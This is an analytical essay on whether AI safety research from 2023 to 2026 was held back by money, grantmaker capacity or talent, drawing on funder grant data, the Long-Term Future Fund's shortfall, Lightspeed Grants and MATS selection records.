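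Berger did not expect the higher bar to exclude many good projects on catastrophic risks. He thought these projects varied so widely in value that most were far above or far below the bar, so moving it a little would change few decisions. But in global health, many charities cluster near the bar. His argument is sound if grantmakers can tell the best AI safety projects from the rest, but that is hard when nobody knows which research will matter.

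He also estimated that the amount of fundable work above the bar had been growing by around 50% a year, though perhaps more slowly recently. But Open Philanthropy's grants for catastrophic risks did not rise much in 2023, and he said it expanded that year more in staff than in funding. If both statements are right, the amount of work worth funding was growing faster than the largest funder's spending on it.

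### Money held and money spent

The clearest example of money that existed but didn't reach researchers is the $665 million gift of cryptocurrency that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021. The gift was worth more than eight times what Open Philanthropy, the SFF and the LTFF together gave to AI safety in 2023. McAleese rightly left it out of his chart of yearly spending, because including it would have made 2021 look like by far the best-funded year in the field's history.

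It is hard to say how much the gift added to the field's funding in later years. One reader calculated that giving away 10% of it each year would raise the field's funding by about half. The reader who made the 2024 forecast assumed that the Institute could sell the cryptocurrency for only $300 million and would spend that over ten years. Another person, commenting on the post, doubted that the Institute knew how to spend the money and expected far less than $30 million in 2024. McAleese's estimate of $5 million for that year, which he called uncertain, is less than 1% of the original gift.

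### Open Philanthropy's technical grants after 2022

In late 2024, an analysis of Open Philanthropy's database appeared to show that its support for technical research had collapsed. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* took the grants filed under risks from advanced AI, set aside those for policy and sorted the rest by subject, in most cases from the name of the grant alone. It found $28 million of technical grants so far in 2024, of which 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI systems can do. The remaining grants, which went to areas such as interpretability, robustness and training new researchers, came to:

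- $62.1 million in 2022
- $43.4 million in 2023
- $10.8 million in 2024, projected from the first ten months

That is a fall of 83% in two years. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied that the website did not yet show every grant from 2024, so the $28 million was an underestimate and could not be compared with the earlier years. The grantmaker agreed that many recent grants had gone to evaluations because of a public call for proposals, but argued that evaluations can persuade people to adopt safeguards. Another reader pointed out that much of the money for training researchers came from a part of Open Philanthropy's budget that the analysis did not cover.

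Later figures support the reply on the amount of funding but not on its direction. Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical research in 2024, about $25 million of it to benchmarks, according to *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025). The remaining $25 million or so is more than twice the projection but still some 60% below the 2022 level, if the categories match.

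Berger wrote that this rate of spending had been "too slow". He blamed difficulty hiring senior grantmakers and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants, and thought his organisation had been slow to see that progress in AI was making such research more useful. Neither he nor Peter Favaloro, who took over the technical grants in late 2024, named a lack of money. Favaloro also cited a shortage of grantmaking staff, and added that his team had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding.

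### Spending in 2025 and 2026

Funding has since grown. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

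These figures cannot simply continue the series that begins with McAleese's $46 million for 2023, because they cover more kinds of work. There are now four published figures for what the same organisation gave in 2024:

| Source | Amount for 2024 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* | $28M | Technical grants on the website after about ten months |
| Berger | about $50M | Commitments to technical research |
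| McAleese | $63.6M | AI safety grants in the public database |
| Coefficient Giving | $168M | Commitments to technical safety, security and field-building |

The organisation's own total is 2.6 times McAleese's. Some of the gap comes from training and career programmes, and some from grants that the public database omits. Berger warned that the database was becoming less accurate because it generally left out money from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna, who supplied about 85% of the funds in 2024. The $46 million for 2023 may well be too low for the same reasons, though probably by less, because the organisation had only just begun to work with other donors on a significant scale.

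Part of the growth since 2024 comes from much larger grants. Coefficient Giving has approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It has also backed Redwood Research with more than $70 million over two years and Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, with $68 million over three years. It has encouraged its grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets and higher salaries. A sixfold increase in funding since 2024 therefore does not mean six times as many researchers, and some of the money will pay for work in 2027 and 2028.

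This growth is a partial test of the 2023 view that the field could not absorb much more money. Within a few years it clearly could, but by then AI systems had improved greatly, which gave safety researchers more to study, and more people had trained to do the work. Coefficient Giving still says that its own staff time is the main limit on its work and that there are more promising projects than people to carry them out.

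AI safety still depends heavily on one funder. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a directory of funders from mid-2026, lists $400 million in AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving for 2025, about three quarters of the total for funders with a figure for that year. For 2026 the share falls to a little over half, mainly because the directory's forecast includes $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation and $100 million from Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit. These figures are best guesses and count some money twice. If the forecast is right, the field will depend less on Coefficient Giving but more on the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, one of the companies whose technology safety researchers study.

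Coefficient Giving itself now draws on more donors. According to its review of 2025, it directed over $200 million that year from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, across all its causes, more than double the year before. The SFF and the LTFF, the most important funders in 2023 after Open Philanthropy, have hardly grown. The directory's estimates for 2026 are about $30 million from the SFF, the same as in 2023, and only a few million from the LTFF.

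### Projects missing from the databases

Grant databases show roughly how much money reached AI safety in 2023, who gave it and when they promised it. They list only the projects that funders approved, so they don't show how much good work went unfunded. For example, if funders had approved the same $80 million of projects, the databases would be identical whether researchers had proposed $90 million or $300 million of equally good work. Money would have been a minor problem in the first case and a severe one in the second.

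The fall in Open Philanthropy's grants is equally hard to interpret without knowing which projects it turned down. Funders rarely publish their rejections, so most of the evidence comes from what grantmakers wrote about them.

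## What grantmakers said they could not fund

For several years, grantmakers told John Wentworth that they could fund every alignment project they found promising and still have money left. According to Wentworth's *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023), that changed within a month or two, and by July 2023 they were short of money instead of good projects.

Wentworth, an alignment researcher living on an LTFF grant, said he was passing on casual conversation. He had heard that Tallinn's new programme, Lightspeed Grants, had far more promising applications than it could fund, and that the LTFF could not afford all the grants it wanted to make. He urged people to give now if they had held back because the field seemed rich. He also thought that applicants might do better by asking for less, and that grants to recruit or train newcomers had become much less worthwhile. He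 did not know how long the shortage would last. Both researchers and donors were becoming interested in the subject, and he guessed that the researchers might move faster.

Most replies agreed with him. An LTFF manager confirmed that the fund could use money. The Nonlinear Network, another new grant programme, had received about 500 applications, most from people who had not applied to funders like the LTFF. Someone else thought the shortage began when FTX collapsed, because its money and promises had drawn people into the field and they were still there after the money had gone.

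The most informative reply came from someone at FAR AI, a non-profit research organisation, who said it could definitely use more money but would still rather hire someone above its talent bar than have that person work elsewhere and donate. The respondent added that the gap had narrowed, and that someone with high earning potential and little aptitude for safety research might now do more good as a donor. This answer to the swap test favours people, even though FAR AI had every reason to ask for money. The respondent also suggested that organisations could make their existing funds go further, for example by moving idle cash from accounts that paid no interest into money market funds, which paid about 5%.

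When Wentworth called the field short of money, he meant money from donors who could tell good research from bad. He would rather have no government funding, because he feared that a flood of mediocre researchers would set the field's standards and then decide who got the next grants. He argued that clinical trials expose useless work in cancer research, but that alignment has no such test. Others replied that machine learning had progressed well on largely public money, and that secure public posts help explain France's many Fields Medals in mathematics. Neither side had evidence from alignment itself.

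News of the shortage spread slowly. In *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency* (2023), a researcher describes spending about six months asking people whether to do research or to earn money and donate it. None of them mentioned that the field was short of money. The researcher started a project expecting a grant, which fell through.

### The LTFF's missing $4.1 million

In a report on recent grants, *April 2023* (2023), LTFF chair Bergal wrote that the fund was receiving more applications than ever, 90 a month in 2023 compared with 35 a month in late 2021. At the end of 2022, the fund had raised its bar for funding to a level that would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. It was still spending about $1 million a month, and Bergal put its reserves at $992,870, roughly one month's grants.

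At the end of August the fund appealed for donations. The calculation below comes from *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023), posted under the forum names of Linchuan Zhang, one of the fund's managers, and Caleb Parikh, who ran its parent organisation, EA Funds.

| Over the next six months | Amount |
|---|---|
| Grants, at $1M a month | $6.0M |
| Share of running costs | $0.2M |
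| Total wanted | $6.2M |
| Donations expected without an appeal | $0.7M |
| Open Philanthropy's match, at $2 for every $1 | $1.4M |
| Missing | $4.1M |

The fund would ideally have spent $1 million a month on grants that met the bar it set after FTX failed. With a higher bar, the shortfall would have been smaller.

Open Philanthropy had limited its match to $3.5 million. Expected donations would use up $1.4 million of that, and another $1.05 million from donors would bring in the remaining $2.1 million. Unmatched gifts would have to cover the last $0.95 million. Donors therefore had to give about $2 million more than expected. In *EA Funds organizational update*, EA Funds (2023) asked for only $1.27 million more, apparently because it did not account for the limit on the match.

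Open Philanthropy helped create this shortfall by replacing its fixed grants to the LTFF with the match, which was meant to make the fund less dependent on a single donor. Claire Zabel, who oversaw this area at Open Philanthropy, wrote that donors should not necessarily read the match as a strong endorsement, and that the money would otherwise probably have gone to other grants on long-term risks. The match therefore moved money to the LTFF but may not have increased the field's total funding. One reader suspected that the LTFF no longer met Open Philanthropy's raised funding bar, and that the match was a polite way to end its support.

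### What more money would have bought

The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) uses fictional examples to show donors what their money would fund. The fund's managers score each application from −5 to +5 and approve it if the average score is above a threshold. That threshold was 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 by August. To create the examples, Parikh ranked six months of applications by score and added up their costs, starting with the highest-scoring. He and Zhang then picked applications at random from each price range, and Zhang blended them into fictional ones.

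| Raised over six months | Score needed | Examples of what the fund would add |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Not given | $55,000 for a highly recommended computer science PhD to study how advanced models fail |
| $1M | Above 2.9 | $120,000 for a machine learning PhD to develop a new approach to interpretability; $7,500 to help a physics student move into AI safety |
| $5M | 2.5 | $75,000 for a gifted master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher; $15,000 to translate a series of essays on AI into Spanish |
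| $7.5M | 2.0 | $85,000 for someone whose earlier grant had produced no substantial results; $58,000 for communications training |
| $10M | Lower than ever before | $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers did not think would matter much |

Quality falls gradually in these examples. The projects added between $1 million and $5 million look reasonable, and a donor could fairly regret losing them. Many of those added after $5 million resemble the grants that made people suspicious of the FTX years. The scores are precise only near the threshold, because the managers did not try to score clearly good or clearly bad applications exactly.

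The fund also said it had never spent as much as $7.5 million in any six months before November 2022, because too few applications had cleared even the old threshold of 2.0. Until then, good applications had been scarcer than money at the LTFF. The change Wentworth described in July 2023 therefore happened both because donations had fallen and because the fund was receiving more and better applications.

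In November 2023 the LTFF published a list of promising applications it had recently turned down for lack of money, again disguised as fictional ones. They included $50,000 for a software engineer with seven years' experience to retrain in technical safety, $100,000 for a student to finish a PhD on how AI systems learn goals from partial information, and $7,000 for a recent Cambridge graduate to write a paper on teaching social norms to AI systems.

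A later list from the Long-Term Future Fund mixed applications it had narrowly rejected with ones it had narrowly accepted. One applicant with a full-time job asked for $6,000 to spend weekends turning parts of a language model into readable programs. Another asked for $175,000 for three years of a PhD on predicting how AI systems behave. The fund did not say which applications it had accepted, so donors could see what kind of project was close to the fund's bar but not exactly which projects had gone unfunded for lack of money.

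Lists of projects that a fund could not support are better evidence of a shortage than a count of rejections, because outsiders can judge the projects. The lists still depend on the fund's own ranking. A reader who thinks most independent research produces little could conclude from the same lists that the field lost almost nothing.

### The shortfall shrinks

On 13 September, two weeks after the appeal, Zhang reported that the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with matching. He no longer considered the fund very funding-constrained for the six months in question, though he said it could still make good use of more money. It could now spend about $550,000 a month, enough for every project in the $1 million tier and about half of those in the $5 million tier.

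Other donors had given the $1.75 million needed to fill the match by 21 December, so the fund had raised at least $5.25 million of the $6.2 million it wanted. The appeal did not return spending to its 2022 level, however. Linch and calebp put the LTFF's 2022 payments at $12 million, while McAleese counted $6.67 million for 2023.

### Lightspeed Grants

Lightspeed Grants, Wentworth's other example, was a single funding round in the summer of 2023. According to Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants* (2023), about five evaluators would judge applications, and the form would take only an hour or two to complete.

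Lightspeed received about 600 requests, which totaled $150 million if each applicant received the normal amount requested and $350 million if each received the maximum. It recommended $9.62 million for 95 recipients, according to the grant list published by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023). That was 6% of the $150 million but nearly one in six applications. A rejected applicant compared the $150 million with the original budget of $5 million and concluded that only about 3% of applications could succeed, but that figure is a share of the money requested, and many applicants asked for large sums.

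Requests are a poor measure of need when it takes an hour to ask for $200,000. Oliver Habryka, who ran the Lightspeed round, gave a better measure. He had found $15 million to $20 million of grants that he would have made by the standard he had used for earlier SFF and LTFF grants, and guessed that he could have found another $5 million to $10 million with more time. He judged that Lightspeed left between $5 million and $20 million of good work without a grant. Some of those applicants may have received money elsewhere, since the SFF was running a separate round with a similar pool of applicants. One reader used a model to estimate, with very wide uncertainty, that the round had only $2 million to $3 million of high-quality work, which the original budget could have covered.

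Habryka's figure is more persuasive because Lightspeed later received more money than it had planned for and reversed some of its rejections, as he recalled in *I'm interested to know why we haven't seen Lightspeed Grants again?*. If a lack of good projects had been what limited its grants, Lightspeed would have had nothing worth funding with the extra money.

Manifund, another new programme, gives individuals budgets to make grants on its behalf. It had received 60 requests in a month and had committed $670,000 of its $1.9 million. One of its organisers guessed that it could use another $1 million immediately and $10 million by the end of the year. This is weaker evidence than Lightspeed's, because Manifund still had two thirds of its budget left and the organiser was describing grants that nobody had yet found.

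Lightspeed did not run a second round. The first had taken about eight months of staff time, plus $20,000 for each of five evaluators, and Habryka thought he would need roughly $500,000 a year to continue. He said that Open Philanthropy would pay only for his organisation's work on LessWrong, the forum where much of the field's discussion takes place. FTX was also suing the organisation. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) lists slightly broader support than he described, with $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and a final $370,000 for everything else. The programme could judge 600 applications and hand out $10 million, but it stopped partly because nobody paid for its staff, so more money could have eased this shortage of grantmaking capacity.

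### The fundraisers' interest in reporting a shortage

Nearly all of these reports came from people who were asking for money or living on it. The reports were not independent of each other. Habryka was also one of the LTFF's managers. Someone rejected by Lightspeed could easily have been waiting for an answer from the LTFF, so adding the two shortfalls together could count the same applicant twice.

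There are still reasons to believe them. The LTFF had raised its threshold to 2.9 before it made its appeal. Zhang announced in September that the worst was over, which would be odd if the aim was to alarm donors. Two managers also gave figures well below the $4.1 million in the appeal. Habryka called the next $1.3 million among the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker, but he was unsure about the value of more than about $2 million and said he had reservations about the fund itself. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager, wanted to fund a third to a half of the AI safety projects he had judged, and thought the fund could use another $2 million to $3 million. The urgent part of the shortfall was therefore perhaps half of the published total or less.

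When a donor asked how urgent the need was, Parikh guessed that $100 in August was worth as much to the fund as $140 three months later. Another donor, Tyler Maule, doubted this. If it were true, he argued, the fund could borrow against the donations it expected in December, or pay applicants half their money now and the rest later. One of the managers replied that extra money would go to additional applicants, who would otherwise get nothing, and that promising delayed payments would cause many problems. Some applications were urgent, including those from MATS graduates who wanted to continue their research. Still, Maule's objection applies to much of the shortfall, because if donations arrive at the end of the year and stipends run for six to twelve months, part of the apparent lack of money is a problem of timing.

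Parikh also estimated that EA Funds spent about 100 times as many hours evaluating grants as raising money. The field's donors may have had more to give than the LTFF had asked for, as their quick response in September also suggests.

At least one donor said they would have sent the LTFF $300,000 to $400,000 that day if they had not suspected that AI safety work was helping companies build more powerful AI. With the match, the gift would have been worth roughly $1 million to the fund.

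### Open Philanthropy's shortage of staff

At an effective altruism conference before Wentworth wrote, Open Philanthropy's staff described a different problem: they had too few qualified grantmakers to hand out money fast enough. In September 2023 Ajeya Cotra, then the only person there working mainly on technical safety grants, said all of its AI teams were understaffed. Its catastrophic-risk teams were hiring for 16 posts.

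Figures in a reply to Wentworth help reconcile the two accounts. In 2022 Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants, averaging about $1.3 million, and the LTFF made 135, averaging $38,000. Open Philanthropy spent 14 times as much on fewer than half as many grants. Judging a small grant to a stranger can take as long as judging a large one to a well-known organisation, so a funder with busy staff will naturally prefer large grants.

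Suppose every grant takes 40 hours to investigate and a grantmaker works 1,600 hours a year, enough for 40 grants. Forty grants of Open Philanthropy's average size would total $52 million, while 40 of the LTFF's average size would total about $1.5 million. A funder with $60 million that made only the larger grants would have $8 million left at the end of the year, while hundreds of people seeking $38,000 each would get no answer. Hiring a second grantmaker would help them, but giving the first another $10 million would not, because that person has no hours left.

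People with small requests then turn to the LTFF, which specialises in them but had little money in 2023. The obvious solution, which the same reply suggested, was for Open Philanthropy to give the LTFF more money. This would have taken little staff time, because the LTFF's managers would have judged the applications. Open Philanthropy instead made its support depend on other donors, and Zabel explained that it was conserving money for the projects it thought best. Lack of staff alone doesn't explain this choice well. Open Philanthropy seems also to have believed that many of the LTFF's extra grants were worth less than its own future ones.

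Another person replying to Wentworth made the related objection that a funder is behaving as if money were scarce when it raises its bar because the field has less money, as Open Philanthropy did after FTX failed. That is true, but a funder can be short of both money and staff time. It may be saving money for later years while its staff cannot get to every project that deserves funding this year.

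The LTFF was also short of staff. Parikh was the only full-time employee of EA Funds, and the fund's managers judged applications around other jobs. They usually took about four weeks to reply and gave rejected applicants no feedback. The fund wanted to double its number of managers. Extra donations in 2023 would have paid for applications it had already judged, but, like Open Philanthropy, it would have lacked the staff time to give out a much larger sum.

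Donors outside the main funders also had trouble finding projects to fund. According to another reply to Wentworth, rich individuals were approaching a few AI safety professors who had no good way to spend the donations. The professors were probably already supervising as many students as they could, and universities make it hard to pass donations on to independent researchers. The donors lacked someone to introduce them to people who needed funding.

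### Idle money in 2026

Coefficient Giving made the same complaint about much larger sums in a recruiting post of May 2026. It predicted that a new grantmaker on its AI teams would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. With one fewer hire, that money would usually go unspent for another year. It had closed one of its open calls for proposals so that staff could find founders and start new organisations, and it had extended the application deadline for the jobs because too few people had applied. By one rough count, between 30 and 60 people worldwide were then investigating AI safety grants full-time.

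The blogger Scott Alexander, who had sometimes judged grants for the SFF, did not see how this could be true. He could name five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, among them MATS and METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The SFF hired people like him for a month or two, and they gave millions to groups that seemed good and underfunded. He argued that either this approach worked and Coefficient Giving could copy it, or it didn't and the SFF should stop.

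The reply gave several reasons why a good organisation might still want money. It might be looking for other donors to avoid depending on Coefficient Giving. It might have worthwhile uses for the money that fell below the funding bar. Or Coefficient Giving might not have had time to look at its latest request. Hiring more staff would solve only the last of these problems, so Alexander was right that the shortage of grantmakers does not explain all of the unspent money.

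Coefficient Giving also expected most of its new staff time to go into strategy and what it calls active grantmaking, which means identifying a gap, designing an organisation to fill it and persuading somebody to run it. This takes far more time per dollar than responding to applications. A small group of part-time judges can pick good applications, but would struggle to recruit someone to lead a new organisation.

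Its recent record partly supports the claim. By its own account, the technical safety team roughly tripled in a year while its grants rose from $40 million to more than $140 million, with about the same impact per dollar. If good projects had been scarce, the extra staff should have had to fund worse ones. But the team rated its own grants, and many more projects were looking for money by then.

Employers advertising jobs have as much reason to report a staff shortage as charities have to report a shortage of donations. Alexander had stopped urging his friends to apply for such jobs, because organisations would beg for people and then reject the thousands who applied. Coefficient Giving replied that it did hire recent graduates for general grantmaking posts, and gave four examples. Another reader pointed out that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford. Grantmakers were scarce at least partly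 because Coefficient Giving set a high standard for hiring them.

### The LTFF's closure and the expected AI fortunes

In August 2026 the LTFF announced that it was closing. It had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million. It still had about $3.7 million, so it was not short of money this time. The managers planned to give three quarters of the remaining money to existing applicants and other projects on long-term risks, and the rest to a successor.

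EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) gives other reasons for closing the fund. The managers had found work they thought more valuable, and other funders now made many of the small grants that almost nobody had offered in 2017. Grants to individuals, companies and projects close to politics had also created legal trouble for the charity that housed the fund.

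Parikh, who had led the LTFF, disagreed with Coefficient Giving about what was holding the field back. He thought the field's failure to notice important but unfashionable ideas was a bigger obstacle to spending billions of dollars well than a shortage of time to evaluate grants. Full-time grantmakers, in his view, were badly placed to notice these ideas because they spent so little time doing the field's work themselves. He thought hiring more grantmakers would move money faster, but not necessarily to better projects.

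Much of the LTFF's remaining money was to go through Lightcone Commons, which Habryka had recently started. As with Lightspeed, evaluators rank the projects, and each funder decides how much to rely on each evaluator. The first round was expected to give away $15 million to $25 million, roughly twice what Lightspeed had given away, with further rounds about every three months.

The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time head, and its grants will typically be below $150,000. EA Funds argued at the launch that the field has plenty of programmes for developing people but too few organisations to employ them and too few founders to start new ones. A first grant of $25,000 could determine whether someone risks leaving a safe job to start an organisation. The new fund had about $1 million and was asking for more because it saw enough opportunities to spend several times that amount.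 Its appeal for money is consistent with a shortage of founders if small grants produce founders.

Small donors had lost some of their usual options. Longview Philanthropy was also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) explains that the charity, which recommends funds to donors, could not apply its assessment of the Long-Term Future Fund to a new fund with a different team.

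These plans assume that a lot of money is coming. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that fortunes made in AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what people intend to give to charity, for all causes. Anthropic's staff own much of the money that AI safety funders hope for. The company's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Forbes estimated that each owns about 1.8% of the company. If so, their pledges were worth about $38 billion in February 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. Other employees have also pledged shares.

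The pledges are not legally binding, and Anthropic's shares could lose much of their value before anyone sells them. In 2022, some people in the field left their jobs because FTX's money seemed certain, and a few months later they were competing for grants from the remaining funders. If the Anthropic money arrives, the field will need many more people to judge grants and run new organisations. Otherwise, organisations founded in expectation of it will be looking for donors in much the same position as the LTFF's applicants in 2023.

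## What application and hiring numbers show about talent

MATS received 461 applications for its summer 2023 round and gave research places to 60 people. On their own, these numbers could mean that capable people outnumbered the places, that most applicants were not good enough or, as McAleese guessed, that mentors were scarce.

### How MATS fills its places

MATS picks its mentors before its trainees, whom it calls scholars. Researchers offer to supervise, and MATS chooses those whose work seems most likely to reduce catastrophic risk, with some allowance for untested ideas. Each mentor says how many scholars they would take. MATS then divides the places it can pay for among the mentors, so a new mentor may get one scholar and an experienced mentor four. Mentors usually set their own test questions and choose their own scholars.

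The call for the summer round, *SERI MATS*, opened on 8 April 2023 and closed a month later. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) reports that mentors admitted 69 people, or 15% of applicants, to a month of remote training. Two mentors then made a second selection, which left 60 people for the eight-week research phase, most of them in an office in Berkeley. Scholars received housing and $40 an hour, and often had only an hour or two a week with their mentor. MATS accepted 25 of the 33 scholars who applied to continue for another four months, based partly on whether the LTFF or another funder had already backed them.

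### Whether money, mentors or quality set the limit

The MATS organisers wrote that a shortage of funds capped the number of scholars in the summer round, but also that mentor time was the main bottleneck. Both can be true if the money ran out first and the mentors' time would have run out soon afterwards.

The next round gives better evidence, because MATS made each place cheaper by cutting the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour. Former scholars had said they would have come for less. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) reports that the saving made room for about 18 more people in a round of 63. MATS had suitable applicants for those places and mentors willing to take them, so money was the limit. Ten weeks of stipends for 18 people come to about $216,000, before housing and office space. Even then, MATS could not admit as many scholars as its mentors wanted,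 and it described the applicants who narrowly missed out as "generally quite talented". Its call for that round, *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24*, asked readers for donations to support more scholars.

Mentor time was still scarce. In the winter round, 95% of mentors said that an additional scholar would slow their own projects. MATS's fundraising also depended partly on how much funders liked its mentors, so one more respected mentor could have increased both supervision and funding.

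Some evidence suggests that few applicants were good enough. One mentor in the summer round rejected every applicant because none met their standard. The organisers also thought that some of the 60 scholars were unlikely to do research valuable enough to justify mentoring them, and planned to select more strictly. The mentors were more positive, rating their enthusiasm for a scholar continuing their research at 7 out of 10 or higher in 94% of cases, though they were judging people they had picked themselves.

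The most useful missing evidence is how the applicants MATS narrowly rejected did later. If they did as well as those it narrowly accepted, MATS was turning away capable researchers. If they did much worse, either the selection was accurate or the programme itself made the difference. To tell which, someone would have to judge both groups' work from the time they applied, without knowing who got in.

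*MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis that appears to use the programme's internal records, comes closest to this. Across three later rounds, the information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of the people admitted. A coding test strongly predicted who got in but had almost no relation to those ratings. These results suggest that selection involves a good deal of luck and that MATS probably rejects some people who would have done well. They don't show that the rejected applicants were as good on average, because mentors rated only the people who got in, and a test that separates strong applicants from weak ones can look useless among people who all did well on it.

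### What MATS graduates did next

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) surveyed people who had attended the first four rounds, up to summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 49% had a job or internship in alignment and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only 46% of graduates replied, so there were roughly 157 in all. The share still working on alignment would be 36% if none of those who didn't reply had stayed in the field, and 90% if all of them had. The true share is probably nearer the top of that range than the bottom, but successful graduates had more reason to reply.

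The 29% working independently could be evidence for either side, since some people prefer to work alone while others do it because nobody has hired them, and depend on short grants. One graduate had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful to live on. When asked what would help them, 39% mentioned job recommendations. In the winter round, scholars were more likely to name funding as an obstacle to their careers at the end of the programme than at the start.

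Most of these people would still have been working or doing research without MATS. Before the summer round, half the scholars expected that they would otherwise have done research on their own, and 41% that they might have worked at a technology company (they could choose more than one answer). The number of graduates therefore overstates the programme's contribution. Later results are encouraging but limited. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 75% of the 36 people who stayed on after the winter round published something, including forum posts and code. MATS now says that 75% of everyone who attended before 2026 works in AI alignment, transparency or security.

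### Hobbhahn's case for more organisations

Marius Hobbhahn thought AI safety had too few jobs. He had recently started Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and in September 2023 he argued that the field needed many more organisations like it. His first hiring round had drawn far more people who met a reasonable standard than he could employ, and he thought there were enough of them to staff a handful of new organisations. Many of these applicants could have worked at Google or Meta, or already did.

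He guessed that there were between two and twenty capable people for each available post, depending on the hiring standard. The lower figure counts people who could contribute within a month of being hired, and the higher one counts people who could do so within six months with good supervision. He had no formal method and could not publish the underlying numbers. They came from his own applicants, people whom other organisations and training programmes had turned down, and conversations with employers.

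He didn't think independent research was a solution, because people with families or established careers rarely give up a salary for a six-month grant, and most people work better in a team. He wanted at least half of MATS scholars to find jobs straight after the programme and thought the field was far short of that. The later survey's figure of 49% is close to his target, but it includes many people who had finished the programme a year or more earlier, and some who were interns or had gone back to university.

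Hobbhahn also argued, more speculatively, that the field would have to grow about a thousandfold if alignment is as hard as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme, which employed 130,000 and 400,000 people. If transformative AI arrived around 2040, as one forecast predicted, the field would have to grow tenfold every five years. Hobbhahn expected transformative AI by 2033 or sooner, which would require tenfold growth every two years, and he doubted that existing organisations could expand that fast. The comparison is weak, because most of the people on those two projects were building things that scientists already roughly knew how to build.

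He proposed that funders offer a standard package of $250,000 to $500,000 for five people to work together for six months. If the group failed, its members could join another organisation, and little would have been lost, since most of them would not otherwise have worked on the problem.

Critics of this idea said the field lacked good research plans and people able to lead them, and that new groups would have nothing worthwhile to do. Hobbhahn agreed that such leaders were rare but thought people could learn to lead research by doing it. A new group could spend its first year repeating other people's experiments or taking on work that established organisations wanted to hand over. He said many of the best mentors worked at large AI companies, where they had few reasons to take on newcomers, but some junior researchers could already supervise others.

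Another objection was that a few exceptional researchers produce most of the useful work and already have jobs. Hobbhahn replied that nobody can reliably identify these people in advance, and that even the best researchers get more done with a team. The weak results from MATS's application data support his first point. He gave more weight to the risk that a new organisation might speed up AI development. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a large grant early on, and OpenAI had become one of the biggest developers. He thought funders could limit this risk by choosing founders with a record of caring about safety, and that a group with less than about $50 million could not train a leading model.

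Ajeya Cotra replied that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on AI safety and was open to funding new organisations, but that someone who started one after reading Hobbhahn's argument might not find it easy to get a grant. If funders had money and capable applicants were plentiful, the field was short of founders whom funders trusted, which is also a shortage of talent. Hobbhahn's evidence suggests that the field had enough good junior researchers, but it doesn't show that there were enough people to employ and direct them.

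Training programmes produce some founders. One former scholar told MATS that Apollo would not exist without the programme, and others started Timaeus, Cadenza Labs and PRISM Eval. Mentors in the winter 2023–24 round thought that 16% of the scholars they assessed, about nine people, could found a new AI safety research organisation, though it is much easier to make that judgement than to give someone half a million dollars to try.

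### Britain's taskforce, where the money came first

The British government had money for AI safety before it had the people to do the work. It announced £100 million for its Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth arrived as chair in June, the responsible department employed one AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who was advising the minister. Hogarth gives this figure in the *Fourth progress report* (2024) of the AI Safety Institute, as the taskforce was renamed in November 2023.

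| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | Government announces £100 million |
| June 2023 | One AI researcher in the department |
| 30 October 2023 | Research team has tripled its capacity and has 150 years of combined experience |
| May 2024 | More than 30 technical researchers |

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), as the body was briefly called, described itself in its first progress report as a start-up inside government whose job was to build a team that could judge the risks of the most advanced models. Parallel Parliament (2023) contains the minister's statement to Parliament that September, twelve weeks after Hogarth's appointment. The October figures come from the second report by Hogarth (2023), issued two days before the Bletchley summit. The total of 150 years of experience shows little about how senior the new staff were, since it could mean 15 people with ten years each or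 30 with five. Jade Leung, one senior recruit, joined that October and later became chief technology officer.

The Frontier AI Taskforce found hiring hard even with a large budget. It wrote in its second report that its hardest challenge had been persuading leading researchers to join the government. Pay for machine learning researchers had "ballooned", and AI companies also offered prestige and the chance to learn from the field's best people. The taskforce was still advertising for software and research engineers, according to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* (2023). Computer Weekly also reported that the taskforce hoped to compete by giving researchers the resources they would have at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI.

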